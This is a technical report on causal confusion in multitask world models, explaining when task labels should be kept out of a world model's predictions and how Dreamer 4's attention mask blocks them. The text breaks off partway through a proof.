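# Causal confusion in action-conditioned world models: keeping the task out of the predictions

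## World models, task labels and causal confusion

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. An agent, such as a robot, uses it to predict the results of an action before taking it. Causal confusion is a learned dependence on something that correlates with an outcome in the training data but does not cause it. It can arise when one world model is used for many tasks. The agent then receives a task label, an input that specifies its task ("mine a diamond", "open the drawer"), and the model's predictions can come to depend on the label as well as on the actions. An agent that plans with such predictions counts on outcomes that its actions would not cause.

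### What a world model predicts

A world model is a conditional probability distribution, p(x′ | h, a), over the next observation x′, given the history h of observations and actions so far and a candidate action a. The output is a distribution because the history rarely determines what comes next. For example, a closed chest may hold iron or nothing. To look more than one step ahead, the agent generates a rollout by repeatedly drawing one x′ from the distribution, adding it to the history, picking another action and running the model again.

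Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that people also use "world model" for simulators, learned compressions of observations and the implicit knowledge inside a large generative model. In this report, the term always means a predictor that takes actions as input.

An agent can use such a predictor for search. It tries many sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted outcomes, carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again from what it then observes. The alternative is imagination training, which is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical score) on rollouts from the model instead of experience in the real environment. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learns this way. It was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and did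 not interact with the game until the evaluation, where it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of hour-long episodes. That rate is low for a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but Dreamer 4 was the first agent to succeed at it from recordings alone.

Search and imagination training both need correct predictions for actions that nobody took in that situation. Both favour whichever action has the best predicted outcome, so errors do not average out. If the model predicts too good an outcome for one useless action, the agent will tend to choose that action.

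### Policy, reward and value

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given the history. The reward is a number that scores each step. Dreamer 4's Minecraft rewards are sparse and binary, so the agent gets 1 when it accomplishes a task and 0 at every other step. The value of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997, so at Minecraft's 20 steps per second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one. An estimate of the value lets the policy learn from a rollout that stops before the task is finished.

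The action, reward and value outputs all have to depend on the task. When a player stands in front of a tree, a good policy chops it if the task is to gather wood, but walks past if the task is to find a diamond and the player already has enough wood. A log that drops to the ground earns a reward only under the first task. The value also differs because it adds up these rewards and assumes future actions that depend on the task. Dreamer 4 therefore conditions all three outputs on one of 20 task labels.

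The player's task doesn't directly affect the next video frame. If the player presses the same button in the same spot, the tree takes the same damage whatever the task.

### Confounders and interventions

Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a commuter who checks the forecast takes an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. A neighbour who records only umbrellas and wet streets will find that the street gets wet on 79 per cent of umbrella days. This figure is accurate and predicts well as long as the commuter decides when to take the umbrella. But if the neighbour made the commuter take an umbrella every day, the street would still get wet on only 30 per cent of days.

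The coming weather is a confounder, a hidden factor that influenced both the actions and the outcomes in the data. It affected the commuter's choice through the forecast, and it wets the street directly. Making the commuter take an umbrella is an intervention. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, the notation do(a) means setting the action a from outside, regardless of what would have led the person to choose it. In the example, p(wet | umbrella) is 0.79 and p(wet | do(umbrella)) is 0.30. On a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, do(a) deletes every arrow that points into a.

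A planning agent's data come from a behaviour policy, the rule or person that chose the recorded actions, and those choices may have depended on factors that the recordings omit. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) analyse this problem for a linear system with Gaussian noise. They find that even the best predictor fitted to unlimited recordings of this kind has an expected squared error under intervention at least as large as the square of the shift that the hidden factor produces.

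Kori and Russo state conditions under which the problem disappears for world models. The ordinary conditional probability equals the interventional one if the recorded actions were random, or if nothing unmeasured influenced both action and outcome given the state. They also assume that every action had some chance of occurring in every state, and that the outcome recorded for an action is the one that setting the action would have produced. If these conditions don't hold, the learned transition is "only a predictive conditional".

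### How attention moves information

Dreamer 4, like many recent world models, is a transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers representing things such as image patches, actions or task labels. Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a content vector v (textbooks call v the "value", but it is unrelated to the value of a situation). The softmax function turns the matches between token i's query and each token j's key into positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each i, with better matches getting larger weights. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. An attention mask determines which tokens may receive information from which others by forcing the forbidden weights to zero. Because a transformer repeats attention over many layers, information can also travel indirectly,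 from one token to a second in an early layer and then to a third in a later one.

Dreamer 4 uses what engineers call a "causal" mask, which lets tokens attend only to their own time step and earlier ones. The mask keeps future information out of the predictions but does not address confounders.

### Causal confusion in policies

The term "causal confusion" comes from research on policies, not world models. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. Their example is a driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The light and the braking nearly always go together in the recordings, so the policy can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. This fails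 on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard masked out has less information but drives better, because it learns to watch for pedestrians.

The notation from the umbrella example applies here. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that switching the light on by hand would leave the probability of braking at its ordinary low level, however high that probability is among frames where the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) identifies the hidden confounder as the hazard on the road, which causes both the braking and the light.

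De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard control problems: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave only one of them the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that policy received the action as an extra number in the state, and the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it saw the action as a symbol drawn on the screen, and the other saw the original image. Both policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had lower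 validation loss but also lower reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the worse one.

They planted the misleading input themselves, so their experiments don't show how often the fault occurs on its own. As evidence that it does occur, they cite an earlier driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions, though the counts vary too widely to be strong evidence. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, so their results show the same symptom but not necessarily the same fault.

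The remedy in the 2019 paper was to train one policy that can work from any subset of the inputs, run it in the environment with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. Tens of episodes were enough on MountainCar and Hopper. The method needs an environment to act in or an expert to query, and it works noticeably worse when the inputs do not separate into distinct factors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) removed the need for an environment or expert by focusing on one known source of confusion, the previous action. Learned reward functions can have the same fault. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from human preferences relied on the wrong features, even with large numbers of preferences.

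*CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies causal confusion in robot policies called world action models, which generate future video and actions together, usually from a written instruction. To predict the video, such a model has to represent the whole scene, including the tablecloth and the clutter behind the table. But to stack one block on another, the arm needs only the positions of the two blocks and the state of the gripper. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can fit the demonstrations well and still use the tablecloth to compute its actions. Under some technical conditions, limiting how many internal variables feed the actions prevents this.

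The practical version adds an attention path to NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 that concentrates the action output on a few tokens, and leaves the training objective for video prediction unchanged. On 17 simulated household tasks, the average success rate rose from 24 to 43 per cent; 13 tasks improved and four got worse. On the four tasks where the new policy did best, restricting its view to the selected visual tokens cut success from 71 to 60 per cent, while restricting it to the same number of random tokens cut success to about 25 per cent. The selected tokens therefore carry most of what the policy needs on those tasks. It is less clear whether clutter had been misleading the original policy, because the baseline lacked the extra path, the new policy keeps the old unrestricted path open, and the main robot trials measure success without changing the tablecloth to see whether the actions change.

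### Causal confusion in the predictor

In all of these cases the wrong input reaches the part of the system that chooses or scores actions, but it can also reach the predictor. For example, a world model might learn from labelled Minecraft recordings. Many recordings labelled "mine a diamond" end with a diamond in view because the players went deep underground and dug in sensible places. If the predictor receives the label, it can lower its training error by raising the probability of a diamond whenever that label is present. Later, the agent digs at random in a meadow in an imagined rollout with the same label, and the rollout shows a diamond. The reward model counts this as a success, and the policy learns to dig in meadows. The model has supplied p(x′ | h, a, g), where g is the task label, instead of the p(x′ | h, do(a)) that the agent needed.

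This is harder to notice than the brake-light fault, where the driver visibly fails because it waits for its own brake light. A confused predictor produces imagined successes, so the scores during training look good until the agent acts in the real environment.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the term "causal confusion" to world models in this sense. A predictor that learns from expert demonstrations can mix the physics of the environment with the experts' intentions, and it then predicts wrongly when another policy chooses the actions. In Ghosh's example, a neighbouring car at a junction always starts moving when the light turns green, so a model can attribute to the car what the light caused. A task label gives the predictor the intentions explicitly, whereas in Ghosh's setting they are hidden.

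A world model may infer the task without being given a label. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, and found that after the player placed a few blocks, the model filled in large structures that nobody had built. They attributed this to the model not having learned the game's mechanics well. The result is also consistent with a model that predicts from the first blocks what players usually build and gives too little weight to the player's key presses.

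Dreamer 4 uses an attention mask to stop its predictions from reading the task label. It describes this as "crucial for avoiding causal confusion of the world model", because only actions should directly influence the predicted future. Yet Cosmos 3 and similar models routinely generate future video from written instructions. When should the task be kept out of the predictions, and when does the label give the predictor information about the world that is missing from the history and the actions?

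## Deciding whether the task may be an input to the model

A task label can improve a prediction only if it carries information about the world that the history and the action lack. Whether it does depends on who wrote the label, what they knew and when they wrote it.

### When the label drops out

Let s be the hidden state, meaning everything in the environment that affects the next observation, whether or not the camera shows it: ore behind a wall, the weight of a box, the speed of a passing car. Summing over the possible states gives

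p(x′ | h, a, g) = Σₛ p(x′ | s, h, a, g) · p(s | h, a, g).

Once s and a are fixed, the history and the label add nothing, because s already includes everything that matters. So

p(x′ | h, a, g) = Σₛ p(x′ | s, a) · p(s | h, a, g).

The label can change the prediction only through p(s | h, a, g), the belief about the hidden state, because the other factor, p(x′ | s, a), is the physics of the environment and does not depend on the label.

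If the history determines s, the belief puts all its weight on one state, whatever the label is. In chess, for example, the moves so far determine the position, and a move has the same result whether the player wants to win or to draw. The label then drops out of the equation, and leaving it out of the model does not make the predictions worse. The label can also be left out under a weaker condition. The history does not determine what is in a closed chest, but if the person who wrote the label knew no more about the chest than the recording shows, the label adds no information about its contents. A model without the label can then still make the best possible forecast.

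When the label does carry information, we can calculate exactly how much excluding it worsens the predictions. Suppose we score a model by its log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what then happened. With unlimited data, the best model without the label has a log loss I(x′; g | h, a) bits higher than the best model with it. This conditional mutual information measures how much information the label adds about the next observation once the history and action are known. It cannot exceed I(s; g | h, a), the information the label adds about the hidden state.

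However, lowering the log loss does not always help a planner. The equation describes the recordings, where the label may reflect what the player or the annotator knew. If the person or program that sets the agent's task has no information beyond the history, the planner should use p(s | h), and it is an error if the model changes that belief because of the label. The model should use the label as evidence only if the label carries the same information about s in use as it did in the recordings. The action in p(s | h, a, g) raises the same problem, covered in a later section, because a player's choice can also reveal what the player knew.

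Roboticists often use one symbol for several kinds of input that need to be separated here. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) uses c for the "context", such as an instruction or a goal image. Its reward depends on c, but its basic equation for how the environment changes does not. The survey adds that c can also stand for the environment or the robot's body, in which case it may affect the dynamics and the observations. "Fold the towel" and "this robot has two arms" are therefore both contexts, but only the number of arms affects what a motor command does.

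The history can often provide the same information as the task label. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that past transitions help to identify the dynamics of an unknown environment, even when its physical state is fully observed. For example, a robot that has pushed a box once can estimate the box's weight from how far it slid. The longer the history, the less a label can add about s.

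### The player or operator knew more than the recording shows

Suppose a kitchen has two closed drawers with a spoon in one of them, and the spoon is in the left one half of the time. The people who operate the robot for the recordings put the spoon away themselves, so they know where it is. In 100 clips, their task is "get the spoon" and they open the left drawer, and the spoon is there every time. In another 100 clips, they open the left drawer to get a towel, and the spoon is there in 50. At the start of each clip, the camera shows only closed drawers.

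Without the label, a predictor learns that opening the left drawer reveals a spoon 75 per cent of the time (150 of 200 clips). With the label "get the spoon", it learns that this happens 100 per cent of the time. If the operators treated the right drawer in the same way, the labelled predictor shows a spoon there too. A robot that has not located the spoon then predicts finding it in whichever drawer it opens. These predictions give it no reason to prefer one drawer or to look for clues first, and half of its plans fail.

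The correct figure for this robot is 50 per cent, so removing the label reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The rest comes from the operators' choice of drawer.

The same predictor might be right in another household. If the owner says "get the spoon from the left drawer" because she put it there, her instruction is good evidence about the hidden state. But a designer can also give the model this evidence directly, through an input for the spoon's last known position. That input means the same thing for every task, and the designer can leave it blank when the position is unknown. Kori and Russo state the general requirement as causal sufficiency, which requires any variable that influences both of the things being related to be in the recorded data or for the model to be able to infer it from them.

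### The label came after the outcome

A hindsight label is one that someone assigns after watching what happened. It can reveal the outcome even if the player had no special knowledge. For example, a player might dig in 500 of 1,000 Minecraft clips and find a diamond in 50 of those. An annotator who watches all the clips then labels those 50 "mine a diamond".

| | Labelled "mine a diamond" | Other label |
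|---|---|---|
| Dug and found a diamond | 50 | 0 |
| Dug and found none | 0 | 450 |
| Did not dig | 0 | 500 |

If the players dug in places no better than the agent would choose, the action itself introduces no confounding, and a planner should use p(diamond | dig) = 50/500 = 0.10. But also conditioning on the label raises the probability to p(diamond | dig, label) = 50/50 = 1.

Suppose a planner can earn a reward of 1 for completing the task "mine a diamond", or a sure reward of 0.3 for doing something else. With the labelled predictor, digging looks certain to earn 1, so the planner digs and earns 0.1 on average. With the unlabelled predictor, it takes the 0.3. A planner using the labelled predictor makes the same mistake for any sure reward between 0.1 and 1.

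The table has a second defect. No labelled clip shows what happens when the player doesn't dig, so the data fit two rules equally well: "under this label, a diamond appears if the player digs" and "under this label, a diamond appears". A network that learned the second rule would predict a diamond even when the agent stands still.

More clips of the same kind would not help, because the annotator would still write the label only on successes and the ratio would still be 1. Held-out clips labelled by the same annotator would not expose the fault either. Among clips with digging, the unlabelled predictor has a log loss of 0.47 bits, because its inputs do not show which tenth will succeed, while the labelled predictor has a loss of zero. Choosing by validation loss would therefore select the labelled predictor, which makes the planner fail, as in the Pong experiment of de Haan and colleagues.

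The error shrinks as more failures get the label. If the annotator also writes "mine a diamond" on a share u of the 450 unsuccessful digs, then p(diamond | dig, label) = 50/(50 + 450u). At u = 0.1 the predictor still gives 0.53. The planner keeps choosing to dig over the sure 0.3 until u reaches about 0.26, or 117 labelled failures. If the players had received the task before they started and all 500 digs had the label, u would be 1 and the predictor would give the correct 0.10.

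Hindsight labels can do damage even when the history fixes the hidden state. The derivation removed g from the physics because s contained everything in the environment that mattered. But suppose the game decides by a random draw, after the player has hit the block, whether a diamond drops. No description of the world before the hit settles the outcome, while a label written afterwards does. By Bayes' rule,

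p(x′ | s, a, g) = p(x′ | s, a) · p(g | x′, s, a) / p(g | s, a).

The fraction raises the probability of every outcome that makes the label more likely. It equals 1 for all outcomes only if the label does not depend on the outcome. Dreamer 4's task labels come from events in the recorded games, so they could bias its predictions in this way, and its designers keep them out of the predictor.

### Too few recordings separate the label from the action

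A task label can also mislead a model when the scene is fully visible and the label was written beforehand. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 clips of a half-open drawer in full view. In 500 clips the task is "open the drawer", and the operator pulls in 490 and pushes by mistake in 10. In the other 500 the task is "close the drawer", and the operator pushes in 490 and pulls in 10. Pulling always opens the drawer and pushing always closes it.

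A predictor that uses only the action is always right, and one that uses only the label is right 98 per cent of the time. Their log losses are zero and 0.14 bits per clip, compared with 1 bit for a predictor with neither input. A network that picks up the label early in training has therefore already reduced its loss by 0.86 bits, and only 20 clips in 1,000 provide evidence that it has learned the wrong thing. If the operators made no mistakes, there would be no such clips. If the network relies on the label, a planner with the task "open the drawer" could try a push in the model and see the drawer open.

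Removing the task label does little harm here, because the history determines s. Without the label, the network can reduce its loss only by learning what the actions do. Collecting more clips in which people push when the label is "open the drawer" would also work, although extra clips made no difference in the diamond example.

Adding an input always means the data must cover more combinations. Kori and Russo require every action to have some chance of occurring in every state. If the predictor also takes a task label, every action must have some chance of occurring in every state under every label. With 20 labels, there can be 20 times as many combinations. Recordings of skilled people rarely cover them all, because skilled people seldom take actions that are wrong for their task.

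### Different bodies and different physics

Models that control many kinds of machine have the best case for a task input. For example, TD-MPC2 (Hansen and colleagues, 2024) learns a vector for each task, called a task embedding, and feeds it to every part of the network, including the part that predicts the next internal state. Its tasks are simulated control problems, and each task's name specifies both a body and a goal, such as a two-legged walker that should run or a robot arm that should open a window. The observations are lists of numbers padded to a common length, so the fifth number may be a joint angle in one task and an object's position in another. A single observation may not reveal which body is moving, so the model needs the embedding to identify it. The embedding stays correct when the model is used because the task determines the body.

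But the walker also has separate tasks for walking and running, and the same physics governs its legs in both. A separate embedding for each task identifies the task as well as the body. To identify only the body, a designer can use one embedding per body and share it across that body's tasks.

Later work by some of the same researchers differs on whether the task is an input. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, a model built on TD-MPC2, as a single language-conditioned world model trained on hundreds of tasks and bodies. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) instead followed Dreamer 4's architecture and trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks from ten families, including robot arms, walking machines and Atari games. Their dataset includes a language instruction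 for every task, but they do not list it among the dynamics model's inputs. At each time step, the network receives the action, the noise settings of the video generator, 32 tokens for the image and four spare tokens for intermediate results. It can also have agent tokens, from which they read out the reward and the policy's action.

The model can identify the body it controls from two other inputs, whereas TD-MPC2 needs an embedding for this. The observations are colour images that show the body. The actions have between 1 and 16 dimensions depending on the machine, and Hansen and Wang pad them all to 16 and add a mask that marks the dimensions in use. The mask identifies the relevant part of the body without revealing whether the machine is supposed to walk or run.

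The two models also differ in architecture, observations and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. It does show that a predictor can cover 200 tasks without taking the task as an input. But leaving the label out does not guarantee that the model will use the actions. Hansen and Wang describe rollouts that look plausible but hardly change when the action does, and they attribute them to gaps in the training data. Another likely factor is that many of their tasks look different from one another, so a single frame can identify the task almost as well as a label.

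An agent can test for physics it can't see. In *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) trained one policy to probe a new environment and rewarded it when the resulting trajectory made later transitions easier to predict. They passed the information from this trajectory to a second policy that carried out the task. This did better in new environments than common methods that train a policy to work in every environment without identifying the current one. A world model could use the information in the same way, and the probing trajectory contains no information about the task.

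Text can also describe the physics, and *RTFM* (2019), a study of agents that read, shows how to keep such text apart from the task. In its game, the agent receives its goal in one text and the rules of the environment in another. The game keeps generating new rules, so the agent cannot memorise them and has to read them. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) applies the idea to a world model based on DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, and tests whether policies trained in it work in unseen games. "Language-conditioned" can therefore refer to two quite different designs. The predictor should receive sentences such as "the ice monster is weak to fire", while instructions such as "defeat the ice monster" belong in the policy and the reward.

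### People and other agents who react to the goal

The derivation assumed that the task has no effect on the world except through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if somebody else knows the task. When a robot's owner says aloud "bring me the salt", a guest may pass it before the robot moves. An opponent who learns which square a player wants to reach may block it. A model that isn't given the task will mispredict what the guest and the opponent do, even with unlimited data.

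However, the guest responds to hearing the request. If the owner types it silently, the guest stays put, even though the robot's task label is the same. The direct input is therefore a record of who has received which message. Speech that the robot's microphone picks up is already part of the history, and an announcement by the robot is an action, so both fit into p(x′ | h, a) without a task label.

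The case for this input rests on causal structure rather than on an ablation, an experiment that removes a component and measures what changes. A suitable experiment would vary the task and the announcement separately. If the other people's behaviour depends on the announcement, a label that records only the task adds a correlation that will fail whenever the agent does not announce its task.

### Conditioning on the policy

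*Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen et al., 2024) gives the environment model a representation of the policy whose results it should predict, and reports that this improves generalisation. The result seems to contradict the derivation, since a policy, like a task, drops out once s and a are known.

The derivation applies to the best possible predictor, but a real network has limited capacity and data. Cautious and reckless policies visit different situations, so a network may predict better if it can specialise in the situations the current policy will meet. The policy representation then indicates where in the state space accuracy matters, even if there is no hidden variable.

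Task labels do not automatically bring this benefit. A representation of the policy describes how the agent will behave, whereas a label describes what someone wants it to do, which may have little to do with its behaviour early in training. Conditioning on the label would then make the model specialise in situations that experts reach but a half-trained policy rarely does.

A policy representation can also cause the failure in the spoon example. If one operator always knew where the spoon was and another did not, a representation that distinguishes them also reveals what the operator knew. This does not happen if the recorded policies all acted on the same observations that the model receives.

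### CLAP

*CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) trains video models on recordings of several robots and, in some versions, of people. It defines the model as a predictor of future frames from a language instruction, past frames and future actions. The implementation converts the action for each frame into a vector of 1,024 numbers. If the dataset provides an instruction, its embedding is added to that vector, so the video generator receives the instruction and the action in the same vector.

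The model gets most of what the instruction could reveal about the world from other inputs. Six past frames show the arm and how fast things are moving. Robots with different joints share an action format that gives the gripper's position, orientation and how far it is open, with the scale adjusted to each robot. Liu and Shorinwa do not report results without the instruction, so their results do not show whether it helps. CLAP-LANG, a version that takes actions as text, is less accurate than the numerical version on recordings from the DROID dataset. But its text consists of gripper coordinates, so the comparison concerns the precision of the commands and does not show whether task labels help.

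Their planning experiment gives some indirect evidence about causal confusion. For each decision, the planner takes two action sequences from each of two existing robot policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct-2, and generates a video of each sequence. GPT-5 mini scores the videos, and the robot carries out the sequence with the best score. When picking up a measuring tape, π0.5 alone succeeded in 40 per cent of 20 trials, MolmoAct-2 in 75 per cent and the planner in 80 per cent. For a toy lobster the figures were 90, 20 and 95 per cent, and for a fish 50, 50 and 75 per cent.

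If the videos had shown success for every candidate, the scores would have been useless and the planner would have chosen more or less at random. Its success rates would probably have been near the average of the two policies, about 58 per cent for the tape and 55 per cent for the lobster. The planner did much better, so its predictions must depend on the actions enough to be useful. They could still be mildly biased towards success, because planning only requires ranking the candidates correctly, not predicting how often each succeeds.

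A missing variable can make a predictor rely on context. In another test, Liu and Shorinwa ran the model, which was trained on single arms, on a two-armed robot. The model's action input has room for only one arm, so they passed in the command for whichever arm was to move more. The model had to infer from other cues in its inputs which arm that was. An instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" might help, since the arm nearer the carrot usually moves. One additional binary input would identify the arm for every task. When Liu and Shorinwa later adapted the model to this robot, they gave it all 14 dimensions of the action.

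### Tiresias

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct ablation. Its video model receives the first frame, a full sequence of actions and an instruction, and covers wheeled robots, robot arms, 3D games and cars. For planning, a policy that receives only the instruction proposes 128 paths, and a first ranker keeps eight using only the text and the motion. The video model generates a video for each, a second ranker scores the videos, and the system combines the two rankers' scores.

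Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the video model. One received the instruction, one received features of the first frame from DINOv3 (an image-recognition network), and one received both. All three also received the first frame itself and a fixed text for each domain.

| Information used to choose the path | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First ranker only, no video | 0.53 |
| Video model with image features | 0.54 |
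| Video model with instruction | 0.56 |
| Video model with both | 0.60 |

Adding the instruction to the image features raised the success rate from 0.54 to 0.60. The standard deviation between runs of the full system was about 0.013, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The Fréchet video distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated videos differ from those of real ones, also fell from 367 to 274. Without the instruction, generating videos improved the first ranker's result by only one percentage point.

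The instruction helps on this benchmark, but the instructions are hindsight labels. Wu and colleagues gave a language model frames sampled from the whole clip, along with path or action data, and asked for three instructions in different styles. People then checked the text against the video. The instructions describe things that the first frame may not show and that the actions do not cause. In one driving example, the car stops at a red light and the instruction continues, "When the light turns green, accelerate gently", so the model receives the light's future colour as an input when it predicts the video. A navigation instruction mentions that the floor changes from carpet to a shiny white surface.

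Under the rules for robot arms, the text reveals the outcome still more directly, because the language model must say whether the manipulation worked and write "attempt", "not confirmed" or "failed" if the frames do not show success. In use, people only ask a robot to succeed at a task. Every instruction will therefore look like those from successful clips, and the video model can respond by showing successes, as in the diamond example.

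The evaluation cannot reveal this. A plan counts as a success if it ends within about one average step of the recorded path's endpoint and, for arms, leaves the gripper in the same state. Nobody carries out the plan, so there is no check on whether a rejected path would have worked or whether the video of the chosen one was accurate. In the tests of video quality, the model receives the recorded actions, which always agree with the instruction.

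A planner needs correct predictions even for candidates that conflict with the instruction. For three of the four domains, the fixed text requires the model to be faithful "to both instruction and action", but it does not specify what should happen when they conflict. If the instruction is to turn left at the archway and a candidate turns right, a useful video shows what is on the right. A video that shows the archway anyway would make the candidate score better than it should. The improvement in success rate suggests that such errors do not cancel the benefit on this benchmark, but it does not show how common they are.

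Some evidence suggests that leaked descriptions of the future do not explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues compared short commands, instructions built around landmarks and long descriptions of the scene. Landmark instructions worked best, and short commands did slightly better than long descriptions, even though long descriptions reveal the most about the coming frames. The evidence is weak because the instruction also guides the policy that proposes the paths and the ranker that selects among them.

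Part of the gain may also be legitimate. Every instruction for a robot arm begins by stating whether the camera is on the wrist or outside the arm. The video model needs this information because the camera's position determines how the image changes when the arm moves. The ablation removed the viewpoint along with the task. A separate input for the camera would preserve the viewpoint, and extra frames or a map could show some of what lies beyond the first image. Comparing the full Tiresias with a model given these inputs but not the task would show how much the task itself contributes.

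For the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues also trained NWM, an earlier navigation world model, with and without instructions. With instructions, its overall planning score rose from 45 to 48 on familiar data sources and from 33 to 35 on new ones. Predictions of the next frame improved slightly. After ten steps, measures of perceived similarity were better with instructions (LPIPS fell from 0.621 to 0.598; lower is better), but measures that compare the images more literally were slightly worse (SSIM fell from 0.184 to 0.178; higher is better). New sources showed the same pattern. The differences are small and reported without error bars. They are what one would expect if the text helped the model draw the right kind of scene but didn't help it put things in the right place.

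### A decision procedure

The following steps apply to the predictor only. The policy, reward and value outputs should receive the task in any case.

1. List what the label could reveal about the present world that the history and the action do not. If the list is empty, leave the label out.
2. Find out when the label was written and from what. If the writer had seen the outcome, leave it out, or have someone rewrite it from what was known before the first action.
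3. Replace each item on the list with a direct input where possible: the type of machine, the camera position, a mask for unused actions, a longer history, a description of the environment, or the messages that other people have received.
4. If something remains that only the label can supply, ask whether the person who sets the task in use will know it as the people in the recordings did. If a program picks the tasks, the answer is usually no, and the label should stay out.
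5. If the label passes, check that the recordings contain different actions under the same label, including failures. Then train the model with and without it, and compare the two on trials in which the actions were chosen independently of the label. Keep the label only if it improves those predictions.

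## Blocking the task inside the network

The simplest way to keep the task label from influencing the predictions is to use a network that never receives it. But the policy, reward and value outputs need the label, and they also benefit from what the predictor has learned about the scene. Dreamer 4 uses one transformer for the predictions and these outputs, and controls which parts of it the label can affect.

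### The tokenizer and the dynamics transformer

Dreamer 4 consists of two networks. The tokenizer has 400 million parameters and compresses video frames. The dynamics transformer has 1.6 billion parameters and predicts the compressed form of the next frame.

For Minecraft, the tokenizer cuts each frame into 960 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. An encoder compresses them into 512 vectors of 16 numbers each, and a decoder reconstructs the image from these vectors. Hafner and colleagues train both parts to reproduce the frame while hiding a random 0 to 90 per cent of the patches from the encoder. They found that hiding patches made the generated videos more spatially consistent. They then freeze the tokenizer's weights. The tokenizer never receives an action or a task.

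At each time step, the dynamics transformer receives the compressed frame as 256 spatial tokens, along with the mouse and keyboard action, a token with noise settings, and some spare tokens, known as register tokens. To generate a frame, it fills the spatial tokens with random noise and turns it into a frame in four passes. It learns this by reconstructing recorded frames from versions with random amounts of noise. A standard model of this type needs about 64 passes for similar quality, which would make rollouts far slower. The transformer can look back over 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play.

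### Three training phases

During pretraining, Hafner and colleagues train the tokenizer and then the dynamics transformer on recorded videos and actions. The network has no task input yet, so its predictions cannot depend on the task.

The next phase is agent finetuning. Hafner and colleagues insert agent tokens into every time step, and these tokens receive the task label. Small networks called heads turn the transformer's final vector for the agent token, uₜ, into outputs. The policy head predicts the player's actions, and the reward head predicts the rewards. Each covers the current step and the next eight, or 0.4 seconds of play, so the training loss is

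−Σₙ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | uₜ) − Σₙ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | uₜ), with n running from 0 to 8.

At this stage, the policy only imitates the players. In the third phase, imagination training, it learns to outperform them. Each rollout starts from a stretch of recorded play, and the policy head chooses the actions. The reward head scores the rollout, and a new value head learns to estimate the value of each situation.

The policy head learns from the advantage, which is the return of the rollout from a given step minus the value head's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It ignores the size of the advantage, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate. A further term penalises the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This keeps it close to behaviour in the recordings, where the model's predictions are likely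 to be more accurate.

### The mask

An agent token may read every token in its own time step and in earlier ones, including earlier agent tokens. No other kind of token may read an agent token. The table applies these rules to two time steps, with O for observation tokens, A for action tokens and G for agent tokens. A₂ is the action that leads from the first frame to the second. Each row shows which tokens the token on the left may read.

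| | O₁ | A₁ | G₁ | O₂ | A₂ | G₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | yes | yes | **no** | no | no | no |
| A₁ | yes | yes | **no** | no | no | no |
| G₁ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| O₂ | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | **no** |
| A₂ | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | **no** |
| G₂ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary causal mask, which hides only the future, would allow the six connections in bold. The register and noise tokens follow the same rule as the observation tokens.

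### Why the predictions cannot depend on the label

A world token is any token other than an agent token. If we run the network twice with the same frames, actions and random noise but different task labels, every world token has the same vector in both runs. We can show this by induction over the layers.

Before the first layer this is true, because only the agent tokens receive the label. Now suppose it is true after some layer. In the next layer, world token i receives the sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ over the set R(i) of tokens that it may read, with weights

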